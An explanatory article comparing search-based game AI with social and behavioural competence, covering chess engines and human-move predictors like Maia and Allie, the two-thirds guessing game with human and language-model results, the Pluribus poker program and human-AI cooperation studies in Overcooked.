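# Social and behavioural competence in AI systems compared with search-based performance

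## Search, general intelligence and the skills of dealing with people

Social and behavioural competence in an AI system is the ability to predict what people will do, to cooperate with them and to influence them. Chess programs, which can beat every human, rely instead on search. They choose an action by computing the consequences of many sequences of actions and comparing the outcomes. Search works best in a bounded domain, meaning a task with fixed rules, a known set of actions and a clear measure of success. Conversation fits this description poorly because nobody can list everything a person might say next, no fixed rules determine how a listener will take a remark, and observers may disagree about whether the exchange went well.

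Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, complicate the contrast between search and social skill. They are trained to predict the next word in huge amounts of human writing, so they learn a lot about people without playing any game. Many now also work through a problem at length before answering, which is a little like search.

### How a game engine searches

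A chess engine needs a rule that lists the legal moves in any position, a rule that gives the position each move leads to, and a function that scores a position (+1, say, when White is ahead by the equivalent of a pawn). The engine generates the legal moves from the current position, the replies to each, and so on to some depth. It scores the final position in each sequence, then works backwards to the current position. Each earlier position takes the highest score among those that directly follow it if White is to move, and the lowest if Black is to move, on the assumption that Black will choose the move that is worst for White.

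Suppose White has two moves, A and B, and Black has two replies to each. The replies to A lead to scores of +1 and +3, and the replies to B lead to +9 and −5. Black's best reply holds A to +1 and B to −5, so the engine plays A, even though B could lead to +9. Once the engine has found the reply that reduces B to −5, it can skip any remaining reply to B, since B is already worse than A. Engines need this shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, because a typical position has about thirty legal moves, so two moves by each side already give some 800,000 lines.

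The better move depends on the assumption about Black. If a human opponent would overlook the strong reply to B nine times in ten, B is worth 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 5, or +7.6 on average, while A can never bring more than +3. The rules and scores are the same, but B is now the better move because the calculation includes a human model, a component that predicts what people will do, believe or feel. An ordinary engine has no human model and chooses the safe move, A.

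### What self-play adds

Programmers used to write the scoring function by hand, but self-play lets a system learn it by playing with or against copies of itself, without human examples. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how this worked in an earlier program for the board game Diplomacy, which it compares to AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program. Two neural networks start from random settings. One proposes plausible actions and the other estimates how good a position is. On every turn, a search uses both networks to look a step ahead and usually finds a better action than the first network would have proposed alone. Training then moves the first network towards the actions the search selected and the second towards the values it computed. The improved networks make the next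 search better, and the process repeats over a very large number of games.

No human takes part in this loop. That does little harm in a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, because self-play can approach an equilibrium strategy that does not lose on average against any opponent. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

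Self-play alone does not prepare a system to cooperate with people, because a group can coordinate in arbitrarily many ways and people use only a few of them. Bakhtin and colleagues give language as the clearest case. A system that learned to communicate purely by self-play would almost certainly not end up speaking English, so it would make a poor partner for an English speaker. More computing power would not help, because the rules of the game do not specify which conventions people use.

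### Extended reasoning is only partly search

A language model's extended reasoning is the intermediate text it writes before it answers. In this text the model can propose an answer, follow its consequences, run into a contradiction and go back to try something else, and to that extent the process resembles search. But a chess engine that considers a bishop move computes exactly which position follows, whereas a model drafting a reply to an angry customer can only guess what the customer will say next, and any plan beyond that point adds further guesses to the first. The model also usually has no reliable way to score the outcome. Extended reasoning is closer to search where an outside check exists, as when a model writes a computer program and can run it against tests.

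More thinking does not necessarily mean searching more branches. *Reasoning is not search*, a chess player's essay about a combination from one of their own online games, describes very little looking ahead. The player worked out what the next move had to prevent (a queen check followed by a bishop retreat that would shut the attack down), saw that only three rook moves prevented it, and chose among those. A commenter objected that an engine with good pruning and move ordering would also produce a small search tree. The author replied that people find structure specific to the problem, whereas engines still examine vastly more positions. One player's recollection of one game is weak evidence about human thought, but it is a reason not to treat a longer chain of reasoning as a deeper search.

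### Predicting, cooperating, influencing

People often use "social intelligence" to mean several different skills, including prediction, cooperation and influence. Suppose two drivers approach a narrow bridge from opposite ends. A bystander who correctly forecasts which driver will wait has made a prediction. The drivers cooperate when one goes and the other waits, so that they don't meet in the middle. If one driver gets the other to wait by flashing the headlights, that is influence.

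The skills of predicting, persuading and cooperating with people overlap, but it is possible to have any one without the others. A pollster may forecast turnout to within a point but be unable to persuade a neighbour to vote. The writer of a leaflet may sway thousands of voters without being able to say which ones. People can cooperate out of shared habit, with little thought about the particular partner. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) partly separates these skills. In its prediction tasks, the model estimates the probability of a behaviour *y* given a person's characteristics *x* and the context *c*, written *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*), and is scored on how well its estimates match what people did. In a separate strategic task, the model chooses its own action towards a goal in a situation that includes other people's actions.

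Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe, want, intend or feel, and to use it to explain or predict what they do. There are other ways to predict behaviour. An insurer, for example, can forecast accident rates from drivers' ages and postcodes without considering what they believe. General intelligence is a broad capacity to learn, reason and solve problems across many different tasks. Psychologists usually measure it through the general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in people's scores across many tests. The rough counterpart for AI models is general capability, or performance across a wide range of tests in mathematics, programming, science and language.

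### Two thirds of the average

In one guessing game, good reasoning and good knowledge of people can give different answers. Each player names a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. Players who tie share it.

A perfect reasoner can start from the largest possible average, 100. Two thirds of that is 66.7, so the target can never be higher, and no number above 66.7 ever does better than 66.7 itself. If all the players see this, nobody goes above 66.7, so the target cannot exceed 44.4. If they all see that too, the limit falls to 29.6, and further rounds of the same reasoning lower it to 19.8 and then 13.2. After *k* rounds it is 100 × (2/3)^*k*, which is below 2 by the tenth round and approaches 0. Only 0 survives every round. It is also the game's equilibrium, because when everyone names 0 the target is 0, and a player who alone picks another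 number ends up further from the target.

Each round of that argument requires one more layer of belief. The first requires only that a player reason correctly. The second requires the player to believe that the others reason correctly, the third to believe that the others believe this of each other, and so on without end. With real players, these assumptions fail early. If their average is 36, the target is 24, and a player who reasoned perfectly and chose 0 loses to anyone who chose a number from 1 to 47.

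Real players behave this way. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran the two-thirds version with 67 people in four sessions, for a prize of 20 Deutschmarks (about $13) a round. The average first-round choice was 36.73, and the session averages ranged from 32.9 to 39.7. Nobody chose 0. The best choice, given what the others chose, was about 25.

Nagel explained the pattern with a model that starts from 50, the average of random guesses. A player who expects the others to guess randomly answers with two thirds of 50, about 33. One who expects the others to say 33 answers 22. Almost half of the choices were near one of these two numbers, and at most one in ten showed three or more steps of reasoning. The winning choices were around 22, so players did best by reasoning one step further than most of the others. Those who went further chose numbers too low to win, even though their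 logic was sound.

The same groups played four rounds and saw the results after each. In one session the average fell from 37.7 to 20.2, then 10.0, then 3.2. The averages in the other three sessions ended between 8 and 17. Players' choices moved towards the equilibrium, but the most common depth of reasoning did not increase. In every later round, the largest group of players (31% in the second round and 48% in the fourth) chose numbers about two steps of reasoning below the previous round's average.

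The winning number also depends on who is playing. *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) compared contests that three publications had run for their readers, with about 7,900 entries in all. The average guess was 18.91 in the *Financial Times*, where 13 won, 25.47 in the Spanish business daily *Expansión*, where 16.99 won, and 22.08 in the German science magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft*, where 14.7 won. A reader who had learned from laboratory experiments that 25 wins would have lost all three. The rules varied a little, and the *Financial Times* printed an example in which 20 wins, which may have lowered guesses. But nobody could have worked out any of these numbers from the rules alone.

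In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), two early language models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, both answered 50 in a three-player version of the game. Nagel's model assigns that answer to a player who has not started to reason about the others. Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, gave five later models the set-up of Nagel's game, told them that the opponents were undergraduates, and collected 50 answers from each. The target was about 24, and the average answers were 9.8 for a Gemini Flash model, 17.8 for a Claude Sonnet model, 18.0 for GPT-4o mini, 21.2 for GPT-4o and 35.7 for a Llama model. Four of the five therefore erred in the opposite direction from the early models, answering as if the students had reasoned further than they had. Even the closest average, GPT-4o's, may partly reflect memory, since Nagel's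 results are famous and models train on published text.

These models made mistakes in reasoning as well as misjudging people. With only two players, the lower number always wins, so 0 cannot lose, and no knowledge of people is needed to see this. Against a single first-year student, four of the models still averaged between 21 and 26, and the Llama model averaged 45. People also do badly at the two-player game. Alekseenko and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which only 10% of undergraduates, and 37% of the audience at conferences on economics and the psychology of decisions, chose 0.

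Huang and colleagues tested much newer models on the many-player game, against recorded human play, and showed each model the averages of the earlier rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 had the best win rate, at 17% of sessions. Claude Opus 5 won 16% and GPT-5.6 Sol 10%, both from July 2026. Whether 17% is poor depends on the size of the group, since an average player among ten wins about 10% of sessions. The order of the models is more informative, because GPT-4.1 won more often than GPT-5.6 Sol even though it answered only 78.4% of a set of economics olympiad problems correctly, compared with 94.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

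### The questions to test

One game cannot show how far this gap extends, so several claims need separate tests. The narrowest is that a system that searches ahead better than any human also predicts people better, or makes a better partner, without an added model of human behaviour. A broader claim is that models that improve at mathematics, programming and science improve just as fast at predicting people's choices, understanding conversations and persuading people. They may instead improve at some of these social skills and stall at others.

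It is hard to tell whether understanding people in context requires a separate ability. If AI systems' scores on social tasks can be predicted entirely from their other scores, there is little reason to think it does. To show that a separate ability exists, researchers would need to find systems of equal general capability, some of which consistently do better than others across different social tasks.

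## Chess engines and the prediction of human moves

Chess offers a clean test of whether a system that searches ahead better than any human also predicts people better. Engines have been stronger than the best human players since about 2005, and websites keep records of games between people of all skill levels. Researchers can take a position from one of these games, have a program choose a move and check whether the person played it. Move-matching accuracy is the share of positions in which the two moves are the same. A program that picked at random from about thirty legal moves would score about 3%.

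McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, ran this test on games from Lichess, a free chess site. Every player has a rating, which rises with wins and falls with losses. The average rating was 1525, and one player in ten was above 2000. Each of the nine test sets held 10,000 games between players in the same 100-point rating band, from 1100–1199 up to 1900–1999. The researchers dropped the first five moves by each side, which many players know by heart, and any move a player made with under 30 seconds left on the clock. About 500,000 positions remained in each set.

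### How well strong engines predict people

Stockfish, the computer chess champion at the time, uses alpha-beta search. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg ran it with 15 depth limits, from one to fifteen half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's move). It matched between 33% and 41% of human moves, depending on the depth and the players. They also tested eight versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Leela improves through self-play, so early versions are weak and later ones are superhuman. The highest match rate among them was 46%.

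Greater playing strength improved prediction slightly. Stockfish predicted 39.1% of the moves of players in the 1900 rating band at depth 1, 35.4% at depth 5 and 41.1% at depth 15. The strongest version of Stockfish was the best predictor even for fairly weak players, although it played much better chess than they did. This is probably because people try to find good moves, and many good moves are obvious, such as recapturing a piece. Leela matched people more often in positions where one move was much better than the next best.

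Neither Stockfish nor Leela captured any particular level of human skill. Every version of Stockfish, including the shallow ones, predicted strong players' moves more accurately than weak players' moves. At depth 15, its accuracy was 5 percentage points higher for players rated 1900 than for those rated 1100. The versions searching to depths 11, 13 and 15 had almost the same accuracy, even though they differ considerably in playing strength. One intermediate version of Leela matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

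### Why a shallow search does not err like a person

Chess sites commonly make an engine beatable by limiting how far ahead it searches. The weakened engine can get about the same results as a club player, but it makes different mistakes. An engine limited to four half-moves in effect checks every line of that length, so it won't overlook a knight that can take its queen next move. It can still miss a loss that takes six half-moves to appear, even if many amateurs would recognise the pattern at a glance.

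Human players search some lines deeply and overlook others. A club player may follow a series of forced captures for ten half-moves and then lose a rook to a bishop on the other side of the board because they never looked there. Reducing an engine's search depth stops it from calculating distant consequences, but does not make it miss an immediate threat like the bishop's. To reproduce that error, a program needs information about which moves people tend to notice, and the rules of chess do not provide it.

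### Maia

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's program, Maia, uses a neural network like Leela's, but they trained it on human games to predict the next move a person made. They trained nine networks, one for each rating band, on 12 million games each. The same number of self-play games is enough to take Leela from random moves to superhuman strength, so a shortage of games does not explain why engines predict people badly.

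Maia's best score was 52.9%, when the network trained on the 1900 band predicted players in that band. Its worst was 46%, when the same network predicted 1100-rated players, which equalled the best result from Stockfish or Leela on any band. Each Maia network was most accurate for players close to the level it had learned from, a pattern that no version of Stockfish or Leela showed. Maia also predicted bad moves better than Leela almost everywhere, so its advantage did not come only from easy positions.

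The 1100 and 1900 versions of the Maia network chose the same move in 65% of positions, whereas Stockfish at depth 1 and at depth 15 did so in only 45%. Strong and weak club players apparently share many habits that engines lack at any depth.

Maia predicts human moves without search. When the researchers added a small search of ten lines, accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, and exploring more lines made no difference. The search replaced moves that people find natural with stronger ones. Taken alone, this result suggests that looking ahead makes predictions of human moves less accurate.

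### Search that stays close to human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, concluded instead that search should improve a model of human players, since people do look ahead, provided that the search stays close to what people do. Their method, human-regularised search, penalises a program for choosing actions people would be unlikely to choose.

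Let *τ*(*a*) be the probability that a human model gives to action *a*, and let *v*(*a*) be the value that search finds for it. The program picks its own probabilities *π*(*a*) to make this quantity as large as possible:

Σ *π*(*a*) *v*(*a*) − *λ* Σ *π*(*a*) ln[*π*(*a*) / *τ*(*a*)]

The first sum is the expected value of the program's choice. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the program's probabilities equal the human ones and grows as they move apart. The number *λ* sets the price of moving apart. The best solution has a simple form:

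*π*(*a*) is proportional to *τ*(*a*) × exp(*v*(*a*) / *λ*)

Suppose people play three moves with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and search assigns them values of 0, 0.5 and 1, so people play the best move least often. With *λ* = 0.5, the weights are 0.6 × e⁰ = 0.60, 0.3 × e¹ = 0.82 and 0.1 × e² = 0.74. Dividing each weight by their total, 2.15, gives the probabilities in the fifth column.

| Move | Human probability | Value | *λ* = 10 | *λ* = 0.5 | *λ* = 0.1 |
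|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.98 |

At *λ* = 10 the program plays almost exactly as people do, and at 0.1 it plays almost like an ordinary engine. The middle setting produces a mixture with a value of 0.53 and a penalty of 0.15, for a total of 0.38. This is higher than the total for copying people exactly, which has a value of 0.25 and no penalty. It is also higher than the total for always playing C, which has a value of 1 but a penalty of 0.5 × ln 10, or 1.15, for a total of −0.15. The formula gives zero probability to any move that has zero probability in the human model, however good the move is.

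In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues applied the penalty indirectly. They used Monte Carlo tree search, which follows promising lines one at a time instead of examining them all. At each step it prefers moves with a high estimated value plus a bonus, and the bonus is larger for moves that the human model considers likely. A constant scales the bonus and does much the same job as *λ*. (The penalty implied by this procedure measures the divergence in the opposite direction from the formula above, a difference that the researchers did not find critical.)

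The search used 50 lines per move, and Maia was the human model for chess. For Go, the human model was a network trained on about 73,000 professional games. The table gives the percentage of human moves matched. A larger constant keeps the search closer to the human model.

| Players predicted | No search | Constant 5 | Constant 2 | Constant 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 1100 band | 51.1 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 47.4 |
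| Chess, 1500 band | 52.4 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 50.1 |
| Chess, 1900 band | 53.2 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 57.1 |

Search with a loose tie made the predictions worse in every row, as it had for McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, who used the settings of a standard engine. Search with a suitable tie improved them, by only 0.2 points for the weakest players and by 1.1 for the strongest. The improvement also tended to be larger in slow games. For the 1900 band, it rose from 0.8 points in three-minute games to 2.2 in games with fifteen minutes a side and extra time for each move, although the second figure is based on few games. Both patterns would make sense if players calculate more when they are stronger or have more time.

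The effect on playing strength was much larger. With the constant at 2, Maia with search scored 88% against Maia without it, and the Go program did about as well against its own raw network. Search addressed a weakness in Maia, whose 1900 version plays clearly below the level of the people it imitates, except in very fast games. It probably does so because it never checks whether a natural-looking move loses a piece. Jacob and colleagues did not test their programs against people, so they could not say whether search brought Maia to the level of the players it imitates. They also applied the penalty to Diplomacy, where a program has to cooperate with other players as well as beat them.

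Search can therefore help predict human moves, but it helped only slightly in these tests. Training on human games raised the best score from 46% to about 53%. Carefully limited search then added at most about one percentage point across each band.

### Better human models

The nine Maia networks were independent of each other, and their predictions could be erratic. For the same position, they might predict that players solve a problem at one rating, blunder at the next and solve it again at the one after. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao et al., 2024) replaced them with a single network that takes both players' ratings as input. On average over three broad rating groups, it matched 53.3% of players' moves, compared with 51.4% for the best of the original networks and 40.4% for Stockfish at depth 15.

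Maia-2's predictions also changed more smoothly with skill. The probability it gave the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating in 27% of positions, compared with 1% for the original Maia. Raising or lowering the rating of the player to move changed the predicted move in up to 22% of cases, and changing only the opponent's rating did so in up to 6%. The network had therefore learned that people adjust their play slightly to their opponent. When Tang and colleagues randomly assigned Lichess users to play one of the two programs, 41.2% asked Maia-2 for a rematch and 40.3% asked the original. The difference is very small, and people may ask for a rematch for reasons that have little to do with how human the program seems.

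Tang and colleagues point out that no program could get near 100% accuracy, since even the same player will not always choose the same move in the same position. Nobody knows the maximum possible accuracy, so it is hard to say whether 53% is most of what a model could achieve.

Later programs have predicted human moves more accurately than the original Maia networks. In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) introduced Allie, which predicts each move from the moves before it, much as a language model predicts the next word in a sentence. They trained it on 91 million fast games from Lichess. In 884,049 positions from other games, Allie without search matched 55.7% of human moves, compared with 51.6% for Maia. GPT-3.5, a general language model from OpenAI, matched 53.7% by continuing the written record of each game. As far as Zhang and colleagues knew,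 nobody had trained it specifically to play chess. They could not test GPT-4 the same way because the method did not work with OpenAI's chat models, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3, which reached 57.1% accuracy on the same positions. Maia-3 does not search and has less than a quarter of Allie's parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Maia-2 scored 52.0% and Allie with search scored 55.9%, so better modelling of human play improved accuracy more than adding search to an earlier model did.

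Monroe and colleagues used the same kind of network for Maia-3, which they trained on human games, and for a stronger version of the engine Leela Chess Zero, which they trained on Leela's self-play games. The network treats each of the 64 squares as a separate item and learns how squares are related in a given position, for example along a rook's line of movement. It raised Leela's strength by over 100 rating points, and versions of Leela that used it beat Stockfish in tournaments. One design can evidently serve both to predict human moves and to play strongly, but Monroe and colleagues trained a separate network for each purpose.

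### Why search matters more for the best players

Allie can also use search. Alongside each move, it predicts how long a person would think, then explores a number of lines in proportion to that time. Its predicted times correlated with the real ones at 0.70. Search raised its overall accuracy by only 0.2 points, but the benefit appeared mainly among players rated 2300 and above.

Zhang and colleagues also had Allie and the original Maia play 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. They estimated each program's rating from its results and measured the gap between that rating and its opponents' ratings. The gap would be zero for a program that perfectly matched its opponents' strength.

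| Program | Average gap in rating points | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|
| Maia | 146 | 2138 |
| Allie, no search | 127 | 2136 |
| Allie, 50 lines for every move | 80 | 2318 |
| Allie, 50 lines on average, more where people think longer | 49 | 2528 |

Without search, Allie matched players rated below about 2100 but not experts. Searching a fixed amount on every move narrowed the gap. Concentrating the same total amount of search on positions where a person would stop to think closed almost all of it against the strongest opponents. Some players praised Allie for making humanlike mistakes, and one contrasted these with the absurd mistakes of weakened Stockfish. Others complained that it blundered late in games or thought for too long when there was only one sensible move. All of them knew they were playing a program, which may have influenced their comments.

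The clearest evidence that strong search can help predict human moves comes from the strongest players. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, used Maia-3 to list the 16 moves a person was most likely to play and Stockfish to evaluate each one. A small network then learned from human games how far to adjust Maia-3's probabilities based on those evaluations. In fast games by players rated above 3000, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%.

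Carlson also measured prediction error, which is higher when a model gives less probability to the moves people actually played. In a mixture of fast and slower games, this error fell by 4% for players rated 2800 to 2900, 12% for those rated 2900 to 3000 and 22% for those above 3000. Versions trained on the same data without Stockfish's evaluations did not show the same improvement above 2800. The evaluations helped most when the move Maia-3 rated most likely failed to a tactic and the player had avoided it, which is where one would expect calculation to matter. Below 2800 the gains were under 1%, but most of those positions had no engine evaluations, so the small gains do not show whether search would help predict ordinary players' moves.

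Players at such high ratings who secretly copy an engine would make the engine look like an excellent predictor of people. Before Carlson cleaned the data, between 76% and 98% of the data from players rated above 3000 came from declared chess programs or from accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules. Carlson removed these. Among the 105 players who remained in that group, predictions improved for 91%, so a handful of undetected cheats could not explain the whole effect. The result comes from a single-author preprint and deserves an independent check.

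Even if the result holds up, it gives limited support to the idea that playing strength brings an understanding of people. Stockfish did not predict these players' moves on its own. Maia-3 had already narrowed the choice to 16 moves, and the move played was among them 99.7% of the time. The extra network had also learned from human games how much weight to give the engine. The players were among the strongest in the world, and such players' moves are the closest to an engine's.

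### Playing with a weaker partner

To be a good partner, a program must use its predictions of a person's moves when choosing its own, as well as predict accurately. Suppose an engine and a club player take turns choosing White's moves. The engine can play a risky move, which wins if its partner finds the only correct follow-up and loses otherwise, or a quiet move that keeps a small advantage. A win counts as +1, a loss as −1 and the small advantage as +0.2. An ordinary engine scores the risky move at +1 because it calculates as if White will always play the best move. If the partner has a one in four chance of finding the follow-up, the risky move is worth 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.5 on average, which is worse than the quiet move.

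A skill-compatible partner is a program that makes this kind of allowance for a weaker teammate. A human model such as Maia could estimate the chance that the teammate finds the move, and search could then use that chance to compare the two plans. Monroe and colleagues note that Hamade and colleagues (2024) used programs that emulate human play to study cooperation between people and AI in chess. The experiments with Maia-2 and Allie do not test whether a program can be such a partner, because people faced those programs only as opponents.

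Errors in the human model would also matter more when planning several moves ahead with a partner. If errors were independent, a program that always relied on the partner's single most likely move, with 57% accuracy, would predict five moves in a row correctly only about 6% of the time. A program would therefore have to prepare for several possible replies at each turn and prefer plans that still work when the partner does something unexpected.

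## Playing against people in poker and with people in cooperative games

A program can beat people without a model of how they play, because an opponent's mistakes only help it, but when it cooperates with a person, the partner's mistakes lower its score too. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, the program assumes its opponent will make the best reply and expects 3 points, but it gets 7 if the person errs. In the cooperative game, it assumes its partner will make the best reply and expects 8 points, but it gets 1 if the person errs.

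### Why an equilibrium strategy needs no human model

In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent gains only what the program loses. At an equilibrium, the opponent cannot gain by changing strategy, so no such change can hurt the program. If neither side has an advantage, or the players take turns on each side, the program will therefore not lose on average against any opponent, though bad luck can still make it lose a particular round.

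In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each option at random a third of the time. Suppose a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The three options then earn, on average:

- Paper: 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.25
- Rock: 0.5 × 0 − 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 = 0
- Scissors: −0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = −0.25

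In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy plays each move equally often and earns an average of 0 a round, whatever the opponent does. If a player knows that the opponent plays rock 25 percentage points more often than scissors, the player can always play paper and earn an average of 0.25 a round. But if the opponent notices and switches to scissors, the player loses every round. Acting on a model of the opponent can increase winnings, but it means giving up the guarantee of breaking even on average.

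Equilibrium play never wins on average in rock-paper-scissors, but it can in poker, where people can lose money through many kinds of mistakes, such as calling a large bet with a hopeless hand.

### Pluribus

Brown and Sandholm (2019) built Pluribus to play six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker. Pluribus learned by self-play. After each practice hand, it calculated how much more or less it would have earned from each available action. It added these differences to running totals, called regrets, and then chose actions with higher regrets more often.

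The same method works in rock-paper-scissors. If the program plays rock and its copy plays paper, the program loses 1. Paper would have tied, so the regret for paper rises by 1. Scissors would have won, so the regret for scissors rises by 2, and the program will now play scissors more often than paper. The copy adjusts in the same way. In any two-player zero-sum game, the average of the strategies used over all rounds approaches an equilibrium.

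Poker has too many situations to treat each separately, so Pluribus considered at most 14 bet sizes at a time and grouped similar hands. Training took eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent. It produced a rough strategy for the whole game, which Brown and Sandholm call the blueprint.

After the first round of betting, Pluribus used search to improve on the blueprint. The kind of search chess engines use fails when players have hidden information. Suppose a program searches one move ahead in rock-paper-scissors and assumes that its opponent will play the equilibrium strategy. Every option then has an average value of 0, so always playing rock looks as good as mixing all three, although a real opponent could respond with paper every time. To avoid this problem, Pluribus's search let each player choose from four strategies for the rest of the hand: the blueprint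 and three versions of it that folded, called or raised more often. Pluribus also calculated what it would do with every possible hand, so that its bets would not give away its actual cards.

Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus against 13 professionals, each of whom had won more than $1 million at poker. Five at a time played against one copy of Pluribus, for 10,000 hands over 12 days, and shared $50,000 according to their results. After a statistical correction that reduced the effect of luck, Pluribus won an average of 4.8 big blinds (compulsory bets that set the stakes) per hundred hands. This is a very high rate against professionals, but the standard error was 2.5. The result was statistically significant in a one-sided test (*p* = 0.028), though a two-sided 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.1 to 9.7. In a second test, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five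 copies of Pluribus, which beat them by an average of 3.2 big blinds per hundred hands (standard error 1.5).

The professionals could study how Pluribus played, since every player kept the same alias throughout. Pluribus used a fixed strategy and won without learning about its opponents or adapting to them.

The two-player guarantee does not cover this result, so the evidence for Pluribus's success is entirely experimental. With more than two players, nobody has proved that Pluribus's training method reaches an equilibrium, and an equilibrium strategy might not protect a player anyway. Brown and Sandholm give the example of lemonade sellers who each choose a spot on a ring and want to be as far as possible from the others. Every evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, and there are infinitely many, so sellers who each choose a spot from a different arrangement will probably not end up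 evenly spaced. In the two-thirds guessing game, which also has many players, the equilibrium choice of 0 usually loses.

Even in a contest between two sides, the guarantee applies only if the program has come close to an equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm point out that programs for the video games *Dota 2* and *StarCraft 2* beat top players, but people learned to beat them as they gained more experience.

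### Two conventions

Partners face a simpler form of the lemonade sellers' problem. When two people walk towards each other in a corridor, they pass easily if both keep to their left or both keep to their right. Suppose they score 1 if they choose the same side and 0 if they don't. A program that learns by self-play will settle on one side, perhaps because of chance events early in training. If it settles on left and 80% of people keep right, it scores 1 with its copy but averages 0.2 with people.

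Keeping left and keeping right are both equilibria, so the theory gives no reason to prefer one. Choosing a side at random guarantees 0.5 on average with any partner, but a program that knew most people keep right would score 0.8 on average by keeping right too.

A program can also do well by adapting. Suppose it meets the same person ten times, the person never changes sides, and the program switches after a failure. If it starts on the left, it scores an average of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 9 = 9.2 out of 10. If it starts on the right, it scores 9.8. In this simple case, adapting makes up for most of the missing knowledge about people. But self-play doesn't train the program to adapt, because its copy never chooses the other side.

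### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues studied cooperation in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. They share the points for each soup. The researchers recorded people playing together in about 16 games for each of five kitchens, and trained a neural network to imitate them. One program then trained with this human model as its partner. Two other programs learned without human data, one by self-play and one in a group of programs that trained together.

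The researchers recruited 60 people and paired each with one of the three programs. The program trained with the human model scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about as high as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage over each was statistically significant.

The other programs had fixed habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually acted as if everyone would move in the same direction and kept colliding with the person until the person gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play program used only one, and sometimes waited beside it while the person filled the other. The gap between the programs was smaller with people than in simulations, probably because people learned these habits and worked around them.

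Carroll and colleagues also tested search in two of the kitchens, using a planning program that calculated a nearly optimal joint plan for both cooks and revised it after every step. The planner scored higher with a copy of itself than the self-play program did with its own copy. Its score fell sharply when its partner was a simulated person, partly because its plans assumed the partner would move with perfect efficiency. It performed much better when the researchers gave it an exact model of its simulated partner. But with a human model trained on different games, it could get stuck in loops and do even worse than with no human model.

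### Training with varied partners

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their results, that the human model may have been a useful training partner simply because its erratic behaviour exposed the program to more situations. If so, artificial partners with enough variety might do just as well.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tested this idea with a method called Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 programs separately by self-play, so that the programs could settle on different conventions. They saved each one untrained, half-trained and fully trained, which produced 96 partners with a wide range of skill. A new program then learned to play with all of them, and it had to adapt to them because they no longer changed.

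In a study with 114 people, the new program earned higher team scores than programs trained by self-play, in a group, or with a model of human play. People also preferred it as a partner. Including less skilled partners in training more than doubled its average deliveries in games with a simulated person, from 4.7 with only fully trained partners to 10.6. The comparison with the program trained with a model of human play is not entirely fair to human data, because that model had learned from only half of the play in five recorded games per kitchen.

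Varied training partners are useful only if their behaviour covers what people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, where a person might prefer to make tomato soup. A program trained by Fictitious Co-Play added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless. All its training partners had learned to maximise the score, so none of them behaved like a person who prefers tomatoes.

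Later researchers made the training partners more varied. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained a program called CoMeDi with partners that followed deliberately different conventions, then tested it with 25 people. In the ring-shaped kitchen, people scored slightly more on average with CoMeDi than with an expert human partner (*p* = 0.045).

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained a program without human data, varying the kitchens as well as the partners. They also trained it to predict the next state of the game, which required it to anticipate what its partner would do. Each of 73 people played with this program and five others, including CoMeDi and one trained by Fictitious Co-Play. The new program earned the highest average score, although it had never seen the two test kitchens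 and four of the other programs had trained in them. People also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. In games between programs, its scores fell when the researchers removed the prediction task.

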